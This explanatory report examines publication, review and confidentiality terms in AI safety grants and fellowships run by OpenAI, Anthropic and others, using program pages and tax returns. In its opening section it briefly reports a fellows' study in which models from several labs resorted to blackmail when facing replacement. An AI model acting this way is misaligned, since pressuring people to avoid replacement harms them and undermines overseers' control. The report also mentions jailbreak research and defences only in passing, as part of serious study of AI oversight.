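# Publication Terms in AI Safety Fellowships and Grants Funded by Frontier Developers

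## What are these programs, and which terms decide whether the research is published?

Frontier developers, also called labs, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They employ safety researchers who study how the models fail, how someone could misuse them and how to keep later models under human control. They also support outside researchers doing this work through fellowships, grants, funds shared by several companies, and free use of their models. The larger programs all date from 2023 or later.

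Outside researchers who accept funding from a frontier developer also accept terms that affect whether their results are published. Some terms require the researcher to publish. Others leave the question open, or let the company review or veto the paper before publication.

Governments, customers and other scientists need outside research to judge companies that otherwise test their own products. OpenAI says in its *Sharing & publication policy* that it is important for the broader world to be able to evaluate its products, including their weaknesses. But such research can embarrass its funder, and a funder with the power to block it then has a motive to do so. For example, fellows in Anthropic's program put 16 leading models into simulated companies, and Anthropic reports that models from several labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement. Some findings,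 however, are dangerous to release. Other Anthropic fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts, along with two previously unknown software flaws, and a careless write-up would have helped thieves as well as defenders. The same contract term can therefore protect the public from a dangerous disclosure or the company from embarrassment.

### Forms of support

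A fellowship pays one person for a fixed number of months and pairs them with a mentor. Anthropic's fellows work for four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers pitch to them, with about $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar Safety Fellowship, which lasts just under five months and provides a stipend, mentors and credits for its models, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Because the mentor works for the lab, someone there sees the work in progress, whatever the contract's terms for finished papers.

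A grant pays for a project that the researcher proposes. The money can go to a university group, a nonprofit or an individual, and the funder's staff mostly stay out of the daily work. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million per project for research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The program also offered graduate students a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half stipend and half research money. This fellowship was closer to a small grant, since OpenAI planned to give the winners a shared chat workspace and office hours but no assigned mentor.

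In a pooled fund, several companies, philanthropies or governments pay in and one body administers the money, so applicants deal with the administrator rather than with any single lab. The largest such fund that labs set up among themselves is the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists its backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum as their industry body, and several philanthropies. In the fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biological risks, the administrators promised that views critical of the funders would not rule out an award. The Alignment Project is a government-led coalition. Its members, listed in full in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, along with public bodies in Britain, Canada and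 Australia. It is only loosely a pooled fund, because some partners may fund projects under their own agreements.

Free model credits let a researcher use a lab's public models without paying. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), successful applicants to Anthropic's program normally get $1,000 of credit. OpenAI gives up to $1,000, valid for a year. Recipients usually sign no project contract and accept only the terms that apply to any customer, but those terms can still hinder research. Anthropic's program does not exempt recipients from the company's usage policy, even for jailbreaking research, which means deliberately trying to make a model drop its safeguards. Only researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can seek an exemption, through that employee. Some independent evaluators have feared that testing a model this way, or releasing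 what they find, could lead to a suspended account or a legal threat. That fear can keep results unpublished even when no clause restricts publication.

### The programs in outline

| Program | Who pays | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive | $10 million | 2023 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | One pilot cohort, with stipend and compute | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
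| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | More than 200 fellows so far | Since early 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | Four labs and several philanthropies, through the Frontier Model Forum | More than $10 million, in two rounds so far | Since October 2023 |
| Alignment Project | The British government and partners, through the UK AI Security Institute | £27 million, of which £5.6 million from OpenAI; 60 projects in the first cohort | Launched July 2025 |
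| Researcher access programs | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | About $1,000 of credit per applicant | Monthly and quarterly selection |

Three smaller or related programs are useful for comparison because their sponsors have published more of the conditions. OpenAI began a Cybersecurity Grant Program with $1 million in 2023 and later committed $10 million of credits to it. Its Economic Research Exchange, which covers economics rather than safety, opened to proposals in June (OpenAI, 2026). It pays $25,000 per project plus a monthly sum for an assistant, and offers access to usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Thinking Machines Lab, a developer that releases models for anyone to download, offers up to $50,000 of credits for safety research.

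### Gift, contract or stipend

The words "grant" and "fellowship" describe what the money is for but do little to determine the legal relationship between the parties, which takes three main forms.

An unrestricted gift is money that a company gives a university with no contractual claim on the results. The donor may name a purpose, such as one professor's work on a topic, but it is not owed a report, does not own the results and has no right to hold back a paper. Under OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, a page for Fast Grants applicants, money for universities would generally be given this way. OpenAI nevertheless asked its grantees for a quarterly email, a final write-up and publication. Such requests are odd for a gift, and where the university did accept the money as one, OpenAI was probably relying on goodwill.

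A sponsored research agreement is a contract in which a funder pays for defined work and the parties settle ownership, confidentiality and review. University contract offices negotiate these agreements one by one. The agreements commonly let the researcher publish after the sponsor has had some weeks to read the manuscript, but this is not guaranteed. Some British public funders use similar agreements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has posted a standard agreement for the Alignment Project projects that it funds itself, with monthly reports and payment against deliverables. RAi UK (2025), a research programme on responsible AI, requires its awardees to sign a written agreement with any project partner before work starts, covering intellectual property and publication. Partners who leave those points out tend to notice only once a paper is finished.

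The last form is a stipend or job arranged through an intermediary, an organisation that runs a program or pays recipients on a lab's behalf. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows and handles questions about applications. The Meridian Institute administered the AI Safety Fund until the institute announced its closure in June 2025, after which the Frontier Model Forum took over. A recipient may have a contract with the intermediary, a side agreement with the lab, or both, and one may restrict publication that the other allows. If the recipient is an employee, the employer in many countries owns by default what they write at work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its fellowship announcement who signs the fellow's contract.

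When a funder pays a person directly, there is also no university contract office to read the terms, which could object to a restrictive clause and strike it out. OpenAI's *Do you have any advice for my grant application?* explained that the company hoped to give students their computing money directly so that they, and not their universities, could decide how to spend it. This benefits students, but it also removes that review.

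### A scale of publication terms

Publication terms range from requiring researchers to release their results to requiring them to keep the results secret. The sample clauses below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Invented sample clause | Position of the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "The Recipient shall post the results on a public website within six months of the end date, or repay the final instalment." | Must publish |
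| Expectation | "We expect grantees to share what they learn with the research community." | Should publish, with no stated penalty |
| Silence | "The Funder shall pay the Recipient $200,000 in two instalments for work on the Project." (Nothing about results follows.) | Depends on the law and on any other contract |
| Review right | "The Recipient shall send each manuscript to the Funder thirty days before submission and consider its comments in good faith." | Decides, after hearing the funder |
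| Approval right | "The Recipient shall not publish any result without the Funder's written consent." | Needs permission |
| Confidentiality | "The Recipient shall disclose the results to no one but the Funder." | May not publish |

Under both a review right and an approval right, the manuscript goes to the company before publication, but only an approval right lets the company block publication if the two sides disagree. A review right with no time limit can have the same effect, because the company can hold up publication indefinitely by never finishing its review.

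Wording can also leave the step unclear. For its economics program, OpenAI promises researchers independence in study design and analysis, but it "will coordinate" publication with them through a review path to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three aims are consistent with a right to review but not approve. "Appropriate context" can be interpreted more broadly, and the call for proposals does not specify what happens if the researcher and the company disagree about it.

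Terms are hardest to interpret when they don't mention publication, because the effect then depends on the type of agreement. A gift with no publication terms leaves the researcher free to publish. Under an employment contract, the employer's ordinary rules on secrecy and ownership, which can be strict, may still apply.

Contracts can also mix steps. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), the company claims no ownership of the research, encourages publication and requires an open licence for anything published. But the same clause requires the company's written approval to publish any work that uses, incorporates or is based on company materials, or that refers to the company. Company materials include components of its services, and the grant consists of credits for one of those services, Tinker. On a plain reading, the veto covers nearly every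 paper the program could produce, although the company may mean it more narrowly or use it rarely.

### Which document binds

Applicants learn these terms from several documents. The first is an announcement, written to attract people. An FAQ or application page answers practical questions, and a call for proposals sets out topics, budgets and criteria. The agreement comes last, often after selection, and is usually the only document that either side can enforce.

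Thinking Machines Lab describes its grants in three layers, and applicants learn only from the last, the terms, that the company may have to approve the paper. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes research topics and the size of the award but doesn't mention the veto. The next page down, *Safety Research Grants*, covers deadlines and selection criteria and links to the terms.

Labs usually state that documents issued before the final agreement, such as calls and sample contracts, are not binding. OpenAI called the sample agreement for its Fast Grants "just an illustration" and told universities to expect something different. In a disclaimer on its economics call, it stated that obligations arise only from a definitive written agreement. The AI Safety Fund was stricter and required applicants to confirm in advance that they could sign its template, so they saw something close to the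 final text while they could still withdraw. A DSIT grantee signs a letter that forms a binding agreement together with its annexes. One annex is the grantee's own application, so a plan to publish in that application can become part of the contract.

Two kinds of web page bind people without a signature. One is posted terms that an applicant accepts by applying, such as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) and Thinking Machines Lab's terms, although a separate signed agreement prevails over Thinking Machines Lab's terms if the two conflict. The other is a policy that a contract incorporates by reference. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate its sharing and publication policy, so the policy binds anyone who signs up for the company's services, including people who hold only free credits. In the policy, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API but reserves the right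 to take "appropriate actions" to protect users where a paper concerns security or misuse.

A program's public page can therefore be more open than its contract, as with Thinking Machines Lab. The page seldom helps in a dispute, because contracts often include a clause saying that they are the entire agreement and replace earlier understandings. Both the Thinking Machines Lab terms and the cybersecurity terms include such a clause.

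The terms that apply can also be more favorable to researchers than one source suggests. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), for safety researchers who wanted to test models before release, have no clause on publication, but they supplement the Business Terms and so bring in the policy that welcomes publication. Similarly, a university that negotiates a Fast Grant into a true gift has fewer duties than OpenAI's public pages describe.

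Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI reserve the right to change their posted program terms, and Thinking Machines Lab treats continued participation as consent to the new version. A researcher may therefore end up working under a publication clause that did not exist when the project began.

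## What did OpenAI expect of its Superalignment Fast Grants recipients?

OpenAI expected its grantees to make their results public, and it asked them for a short email every quarter and a write-up at the end. It stated no penalty for failing to do any of this. About 95% of the money its tax filings show going to grantees went to universities. OpenAI planned to pay universities by gift, so in most cases the expectation to publish was probably not contractual.

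The program was named after a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. That December, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside work on the same problem. The topics it most wanted to fund included weak-to-strong generalization (how a strong model behaves after training by a weaker supervisor), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems).

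Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students could apply without experience in the field. OpenAI took applications until 18 February 2024 and promised an answer within four weeks of that date.

### How much of the money was OpenAI's

OpenAI launched the grants "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" but did not say how much each contributed. A commenter under a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum said, without citing a source, that Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, provided at least half of the money and that OpenAI handled only the publicity and administration.

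Tax records are consistent with the comment but do not prove it. OpenAI's 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Form 990) reports $5,023,159 in contributions to the nonprofit that governs its companies, up from $1,611 in 2022. Contributions fell back to $4,433 in 2024. If Schmidt gave half of the grant money in the year of the launch, contributions would have risen by about $5 million that year. But the public copy of the return has the word "restricted" in place of the donor's name and the amount.

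The OpenAI nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 complicates the guess that Schmidt gave half the money. To show that it is a public charity, the nonprofit has to add up the amounts by which each private donor's gifts over five years exceeded 2% of its total support, or about $177,000. Gifts from governments and publicly supported charities don't count. For 2020 to 2024, the nonprofit reported this sum as zero. If that is right, no private donor gave it $5 million directly. Schmidt could still have given the money through a public charity that manages funds for wealthy donors. He could also have paid some grantees himself, in which case his share would not appear on the return. So a half share is plausible but unconfirmed. In any case, OpenAI wrote the terms and asked grantees to report to it.

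### The three terms

The quarterly email is a reporting term, so it doesn't belong on the scale of publication terms. OpenAI described it in the FAQ as a brief progress update. It doesn't require grantees to publish or prevent them from publishing, and it doesn't entitle OpenAI to see manuscripts.

The write-up appears only on the page headed "Various fine print", where OpenAI asked grantees to send an account of their research at the end of the grant and said this would usually be the paper or papers they had written. This is also a reporting term rather than a review right, because OpenAI did not ask for the paper before submission, reserve time to comment, or tell grantees to wait for a reply. Under these terms, a grantee could post a paper online in the fourth month and send OpenAI a copy in the twelfth.

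Of the three, only publication belongs on the scale, at the step called expectation. In both the FAQ and the fine print, OpenAI said it expected grantees to "publish or otherwise make publicly available" their results. A preprint or a blog post would presumably have been enough, so grantees did not have to wait for a journal or conference to accept their work. OpenAI placed publication at the end of the grant in the FAQ but gave no date in the fine print.

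The expectation covered research results in general, so on a plain reading, grantees should also have told the public when a method did not work. OpenAI made no exception for findings that would help an attacker, although it had invited proposals on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand deliberate attacks. Grantees who used OpenAI's models through its API were subject to its separate policy on security and misuse research, but the grant pages left it to researchers to judge how to handle findings that would help an attacker.

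OpenAI "asked" for the emails and the write-up but "expected" publication. "Expected" is somewhat firmer, which may mean OpenAI cared most about publication. The difference has little practical effect, because OpenAI named no consequence for failing to do any of the three.

The payment schedule gave OpenAI little leverage either. OpenAI aimed to transfer the funds within a month of preliminary approval, so a grantee with a single payment would have all the money before the research had properly begun. OpenAI could split some longer grants into annual payments, each after what it called a lightweight review of progress, and could then have withheld a later instalment from a group that had stopped communicating. But publication was due at the end of the grant, when no instalment would remain to withhold. A funder that wants to enforce publication usually has to hold back some of the money until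 the paper is out, as in the invented "requirement" clause in the previous section.

OpenAI's researchers could still have seen unfinished work informally, as the company hoped that grant winners would exchange "intermediate updates" with them in the shared Slack workspace. Sharing a draft there would have been voluntary, and OpenAI claimed no power over what happened to the draft afterwards.

### The template and the gift

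Grantees' obligations depended on the agreement they signed. According to the fine print, OpenAI would provisionally approve a grant, confirm details and carry out due diligence, and then ask the grantee to sign a "standard grant agreement". OpenAI linked an example, a PDF titled "OpenAI - Grant Agreement Template 2023", but a search for the file turned up no readable copy. It is therefore unknown whether the template repeated the expectation to publish, made it a duty, or gave OpenAI a right to see papers before publication.

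Even the text of the template would not show what any particular grantee agreed to. OpenAI told applicants that in many circumstances it would work out a different agreement with them, and that applying did not commit them to the example. Two grantees in the same round could therefore have had different publication terms. In its 2024 return, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit "may require" a written agreement and periodic reports, depending on the grantee, the type of grant and the amount. OpenAI did not mention publication in that description.

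The public pages contain no restriction on publishing, which is some, but not strong, evidence that the template had none. OpenAI's contracts in the same period were not always as open as its public statements. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that departing employees had to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or acknowledge that the clause existed, or they would lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known of the provision, that the company had never enforced it and that it was changing the paperwork. An exit agreement is very different from a research grant, and nobody has reported a similar clause for grantees, but the episode is a reason to leave open whether the template restricted publishing.

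OpenAI's plan to pay universities by "gift" matters more than the template because it applied to most recipients. A gift gives the donor no contractual claim, so a professor who took the money and published nothing would have disappointed OpenAI but breached no obligation, unless the gift letter contained an unusual condition.

For universities, then, the expectation to publish was a request. Nonprofits and independent researchers were more likely to sign something close to the template, so the expectation could have been binding for them. Universities received $4,677,000 of the $4,927,000 in Superalignment grants on the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 tax return, so nearly all the recorded money came with only a request to publish. The other $250,000 went to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

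A stronger term might not have achieved much more. Academics' careers depend on publishing, so most would have published without prompting from OpenAI. An enforceable duty would matter mainly for results that researchers tend not to publish, such as failed experiments or the unfinished project of a student who has taken a job. For those results, a non-binding expectation is probably too weak.

A gift also protects the researcher from the funder, even when a paper makes OpenAI's models look bad. A contract that required publication would also be a natural place for a clause letting OpenAI review or approve papers, and its lawyers would have had a reason to ask for one. If the main worry is that a lab might suppress unwelcome findings, a gift is the better arrangement, even though the lab can't insist on publication.

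### Who received the money

The nonprofit recorded no Superalignment payments in 2023, which fits a deadline in February 2024. For 2024, OpenAI listed 14 payments labelled "Superalignment Research Grant" to 13 institutions. They made up nearly two thirds of the nonprofit's giving that year.

| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
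| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan | $272,000, in two payments |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
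| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

Kindora, a commercial grants database, dates the same payments to 2025, a year late. Its 2024 entries also match payments on the nonprofit's 2023 return, so it seems to use the year in which OpenAI filed. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025.

The amounts are payments, which may be smaller than the full awards. The largest is less than half of the advertised maximum of $2 million, but a group with a multi-year grant could have received only its first instalment in 2024. The nonprofit's balance sheet shows no grants owed at the end of that year, but later instalments are still possible, because a charity would not normally record a payment as owed while that payment depended on a review of progress.

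That leaves about $5.1 million of the advertised $10 million unaccounted for. Some of it may have gone out in 2025, and some may have come from OpenAI's companies instead of the nonprofit. In the 2023 return, OpenAI reported that those companies gave over $15 million in grants and API credits, while the nonprofit gave $2.6 million. Schmidt may have paid grantees directly, as noted above. OpenAI also may never have awarded the full sum.

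The student fellowships are the hardest part to trace. The nonprofit reported no grants to individuals in 2024 and none to anyone abroad, so any money that OpenAI paid directly to students did not come from the nonprofit. The payments to Cornell and Pennsylvania each equal one fellowship, so OpenAI may have paid two fellowships through the universities, but it labelled both payments research grants like the rest. The lack of records on direct payments matters for publication because students paid that way were among the people most likely to have signed the template.

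The return also lists only institutions, not investigators or project titles, so a reader cannot use it to check whether a particular grant led to a paper.

### After the team dissolved

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, just as the first grants should have been starting. It had aimed to choose the winners by mid-March and pay them by about mid-April. Kahn reported that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in mid-May, and that OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other work in the company. If the quarterly emails ran from the date of payment, the first ones were due in July, two months after OpenAI dissolved the team.

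OpenAI asked grantees to send their reports to "us" and did not name a person or office to receive them. Some people who could have understood the reports were still at the company, since OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members instead of dismissing them. OpenAI also credited Chris Clark on the launch announcement, and the nonprofit's 2024 return lists him as treasurer and secretary, working about ten hours a week. The nonprofit reported only one employee that year. Clark was therefore linked to both the program and the payments for some or all of 2024, but it is unknown whether he or anyone else collected the emails.

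The loss of the team would have affected the three terms differently. The emails and write-up were of little use without an interested reader, the annual review of longer grants needed someone to carry it out, and the Slack workspace and office hours needed researchers with time for them. Grantees could still publish papers even if nobody at OpenAI was waiting for them, but nobody in particular was left responsible for noticing if a grantee published nothing.

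Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had publicly pledged to it in 2023. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. OpenAI came closer to keeping its promise on the grants, since the nonprofit's tax return shows that nearly half of the advertised money reached researchers in the year the team was disbanded.

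OpenAI's next return should show whether it paid second instalments. It signed its last two returns in mid-November, so the 2025 return will probably appear around November 2026.

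## What do Anthropic and OpenAI expect of their safety fellows?

Anthropic aims for its fellows to produce something public, such as a paper. OpenAI expects its fellows to produce a "substantial research output" but has not said that they must make it public. Neither company names a penalty for a fellow who finishes with nothing to release. Both keep fellows mostly or wholly outside their internal systems, so a typical project contains few company secrets that could delay a paper. Neither company appears to have published the contract its fellows sign, so it is unknown whether fellows have any formal duty to publish or to keep results confidential.

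### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic launched its program in December 2024 (Rumage, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, 2026) as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career engineers and scientists who wanted to move into safety research. Anthropic wrote, "we aim for every Fellow to have produced a (co-)first authored research paper". In machine learning, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work, and co-first authors share that credit. The goal also served the fellows, because newcomers need such a paper to get their next research job.

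Anthropic had some basis for this ambitious goal. In the year before the launch, its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and it said many of these had appeared at top venues.

Later editions set a different goal.

| Edition | Goal for fellows' work | Models and tools | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, December 2024 | A "(co-)first authored research paper" from every fellow | Public APIs and open-source models for all projects | Six months |
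| US job posting, August 2025 | "a public output (e.g. a paper submission)" | External infrastructure | About two months, with a possible four more |
| Job posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Same as August 2025 | "Primarily" external infrastructure | Four months |
| Announcement for the January 2027 cohort | "public outputs, like a paper" | "Primarily" external infrastructure, according to postings for other fellows in that cohort | Four months |

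The new goal is less strict about the form of the work. A dataset or a software tool would count, nobody has to be first author, and several fellows could meet the goal with one joint paper. In the 2025 posting, Anthropic gave a "paper submission" as its example, so a conference would not have to accept the paper. Conferences often take months to review papers, so few fellows could have had an acceptance by the end of a short program.

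In 2024, Anthropic asked for a paper and presumably assumed the authors would publish it. It has explicitly described the output as "public" in each later edition, including its announcement for the January cohort.

On the scale of publication terms, this is a weak expectation, close to a hope. "Goal" and "aim" describe what Anthropic wants from the program without placing any obligation on fellows. Elsewhere in the 2024 announcement, Anthropic "expected" fellows to work full-time, at 40 hours a week, but it did not use that firmer word for the paper.

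Rumage describes the goal more strongly, writing that Anthropic's fellows are "tasked with" producing a public output, which sounds like a duty. Anthropic's own figures suggest it isn't one. The company reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, so a sizeable minority have not, although some of them may still be writing.

The stipend doesn't give Anthropic much leverage over publication either, because it pays fellows by the week for their time. Anthropic had more leverage over the October 2025 cohort, whose fellows could count on only about two months. It planned to decide in mid-December whether to extend each fellowship by four months, based on "how well the collaboration is going". A fellow with a stalled project could have lost most of the expected income, but a fellow who got the extension and then published nothing would have lost no pay. For the 2026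 cohorts, Anthropic offered four months from the start, with a possible extension.

The prospect of a job is probably a stronger incentive than any of this wording. Anthropic looks for applicants interested in working there full-time, and over a third of past fellows have joined the company. A fellow who hopes for an offer has good reason to finish the paper and some reason to avoid disputing its content with the company.

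### Why fellows' work is easy to publish

In its first announcement, Anthropic promised that fellows would do all their research with public APIs and open-source models. An API lets a programmer send requests to a company's released model over the internet, and anyone can download and inspect an open-source model. Fellows worked alongside other safety researchers in shared spaces in Berkeley or London, and could visit Anthropic's offices.

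Under this arrangement, fellows' results are based on material that other researchers can also get. A fellow who has never seen an unreleased model or Anthropic's training data can't reveal them in a paper, so the company has less to check.

In one of the program's interpretability projects, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with mentors from Anthropic, built a tool that draws attribution graphs, which partly show the internal steps a model took to reach an answer. The fellows released the tool for a set of supported models, so outside researchers can now trace how those models work and test their ideas by changing internal values and watching the output. Drawing these graphs requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders without access to Claude's internals could not have used a tool built only for Claude, Anthropic's commercial model.

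The arrangement also limits what fellows can find out. They can test how Claude behaves through an API, which is roughly what the fellows who put 16 models into simulated companies did. They can't examine how Anthropic trained Claude or study a model before release. As a result, fellows can't make some of the findings that a company would most want to keep quiet, whatever their contracts allow them to publish.

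Fellows can encounter confidential material even without internal access. Mentors pitch the projects, and the first cohort had weekly research meetings and a shared Slack workspace with them, so fellows could learn what Anthropic planned to work on next. Fellows' own results can also become sensitive. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic calls this a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to some of its more capable models. Anthropic lists the project among the papers that fellows produced, though a company might want to keep the details of a working defence private. The contract may or may not cover how a mentor's employer checks such a paper before release.

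Anthropic has since weakened the promise about tools. In 2024 it said that "all" projects would use public models, but since the 2026 cohorts it has said that fellows "primarily" use external infrastructure. It does not say what the exceptions are. A fellow who works on one of them could have access to material that Anthropic has good reason to protect, and the public-output goal doesn't cover that case.

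### One goal for very different projects

The program has also moved beyond safety. Anthropic said the program for the May and July 2026 cohorts was designed to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". By mid-2026, a University of Chicago listing gave its purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent". Rumage counts five workstreams: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

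Anthropic kept the sentence about public output through this expansion, using it for both security and reinforcement learning fellows. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Developers build the tasks and scoring into "environments".

Some of these projects are less suited to public output. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a repost of the listing for the January cohort, lists a project to create environments "to improve Claude models" at capabilities in the fellow's own field. A competitor could train its models in the same environments, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to keep them private. Another project, building computing infrastructure for other fellows, might never lead to a paper. Others suit public output well, such as adding support for new chips to an open-source project.

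Anthropic may have copied the sentence from the safety posting without considering whether it suited each project. Or it may intend every project to lead to some kind of release, such as a paper that describes a method but leaves out the environments. Applicants to the safety and security streams can rely on the sentence more than applicants to the reinforcement learning stream, who would do well to ask a mentor whether a given project can be published.

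### Who employs Anthropic's fellows

Anthropic said from the beginning that fellows would not officially be its employees. It gave the most detail in the US posting of August 2025, where it wrote that a "third-party talent partner", which it did not name, would employ fellows and that they might receive benefits through the "employer of record". An employer of record formally employs people who work for someone else and handles their pay, taxes and insurance.

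The benefits included medical insurance and a 401(k) retirement plan, which are typical of a job but unusual for a research grant. American fellows in that cohort were therefore probably employees of the partner, so its default rules on secrecy and ownership may have applied to them.

Anthropic advertised the British and Canadian places separately in 2025, so the US terms may not have applied there. For 2026 it combined the three countries in one posting, with weekly stipends of 3,850 US dollars, £2,310 or 4,300 Canadian dollars, and no longer mentioned a talent partner. It said that benefits "vary by country", which suggests a separate employer, or at least a separate payroll, in each, but it did not say who would employ the fellows. Fellows in London and Berkeley could therefore work on the same paper under different contracts and employment laws.

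Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, is one possible employer. Anthropic called it the program's "official recruiting partner" and said it managed applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace. In a later version of the posting, Anthropic also called it "our official hiring partner", which could mean that Constellation employs the fellows or only that it helps to select them. WFH.team's repost for the other streams doesn't mention Constellation. It tells applicants to apply directly and offers a workspace in San Francisco instead of Berkeley, so Anthropic may handle those fellows differently.

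Whoever the employer is, it would also have its own agreement with Anthropic. That agreement could restrict publication too, and a fellow would not normally see it.

Anthropic does post standard terms for other outsiders, both companies and individuals, who supply it with services. Its *Inbound Services Agreement* gives Anthropic ownership of any intellectual property developed under the contract. The contractor must also obtain any rights in the work that belong to others and transfer them to Anthropic. If a talent partner supplied fellows on terms like these, it would have to obtain the rights to the fellows' work and transfer those rights to Anthropic.

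Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* extends its definitions of confidential information and inventions to the period before a consultant signed. The definitions cover information the consultant had already received from Anthropic, and work created in anticipation of working with Anthropic that was for its benefit or related to its "current or prospective business." Nearly any paper on language models relates to Anthropic's business, so similar wording in a fellow's contract could cover a lot of research.

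There is no evidence that either agreement applies to fellows, and both would fit the program poorly. A supplier delivers finished work to Anthropic, whereas fellows have released papers and software publicly. If fellows' contracts contain similar clauses, Anthropic has evidently not used them to stop publication in general. Still, the two agreements show how much Anthropic asks of other outsiders by default, which is a reason to read the fellowship contract closely before relying on the announcement.

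### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026. It expects each fellow to produce a "substantial research output" by the end of the fellowship, "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models.

OpenAI's "expected" is firmer than Anthropic's "goal", but OpenAI did not say the output has to be public. Under the announcement's wording, a fellow could meet the expectation by giving a finished dataset to an OpenAI mentor and releasing nothing. Keeping work private would sometimes be sensible. A benchmark becomes less useful once its answers circulate online, because developers may train later models on them. A dataset of requests that defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers.

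OpenAI probably wants most of the work released. It describes the program as support for independent research and says it is especially interested in work "relevant to the broader research community", and other researchers can't use work they never see. But it didn't reuse the clearer wording of its Fast Grants, whose recipients it expected to publish. On the scale of publication terms, the fellowship announcement is closest to having no term at all.

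News coverage has also made this term sound firmer. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, each fellow "must" produce one of the three kinds of output. OpenAI wrote "expected" and introduced the three kinds as examples with "such as". It did not say what happens to a fellow who produces none of them.

OpenAI's access terms are stricter than Anthropic's because they bar fellows from internal systems without exception. Like Anthropic's first cohort, OpenAI's fellows have little confidential company material to leak. Their API credits probably also bring them under OpenAI's sharing and publication policy, unless their contracts exempt them.

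The policy could matter for this program in particular, since OpenAI lists robustness and "high-severity misuse domains" among its priority areas. A fellow who finds a reliable way to get dangerous instructions out of an OpenAI model would be writing on a topic OpenAI asked for, but OpenAI has reserved the right to intervene in that kind of paper.

### The application form and the missing contract

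OpenAI referred applicants to the application form for pay, benefits and eligibility, and stopped taking applications on 3 May. Scholars World, a Nigerian website that lists scholarships, seems to have copied much of the form. It tells people with unusual visa situations to "elaborate in the appropriate section below", but its listing has no such section, so the instruction probably comes from the form.

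According to the listing, fellows receive $3,850 a week, computing worth up to about $15,000 a month and a place at Constellation. They work 40 hours a week with mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, and the listing names 16 of these mentors. Particle.news gives the same figures for pay and computing. The listing doesn't mention publication, ownership or confidentiality. This is weak evidence that the form omitted them too, because a scholarship website has little reason to copy such terms.

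One sentence in the Scholars World listing for OpenAI's program closely resembles one of Anthropic's. Both say fellows work "primarily" with external infrastructure, and both give open-source models and public APIs as examples. Anthropic's sentence then mentions "the goal of producing a public output", while the listing's ends by ruling out access to internal systems. Whoever wrote the OpenAI version may have started from Anthropic's and dropped the part about public output, though Scholars World could also have shortened the text. Both programs used Constellation, which may explain the similarity.

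OpenAI's announcement does not name the contracting party, which could again be Constellation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Constellation also offers its own fellowship, Astra, with a stipend of $8,400 a month, so it could presumably pay OpenAI's fellows too.

Scholars World says that fellows can come on a J-1 visa, which the United States issues for exchange programs and which requires an officially approved sponsor. The sponsor takes formal responsibility for the fellows but need not be the organisation that signs the research contract. Scholars World does not name the sponsor, which could be Constellation, OpenAI or a specialist agency.

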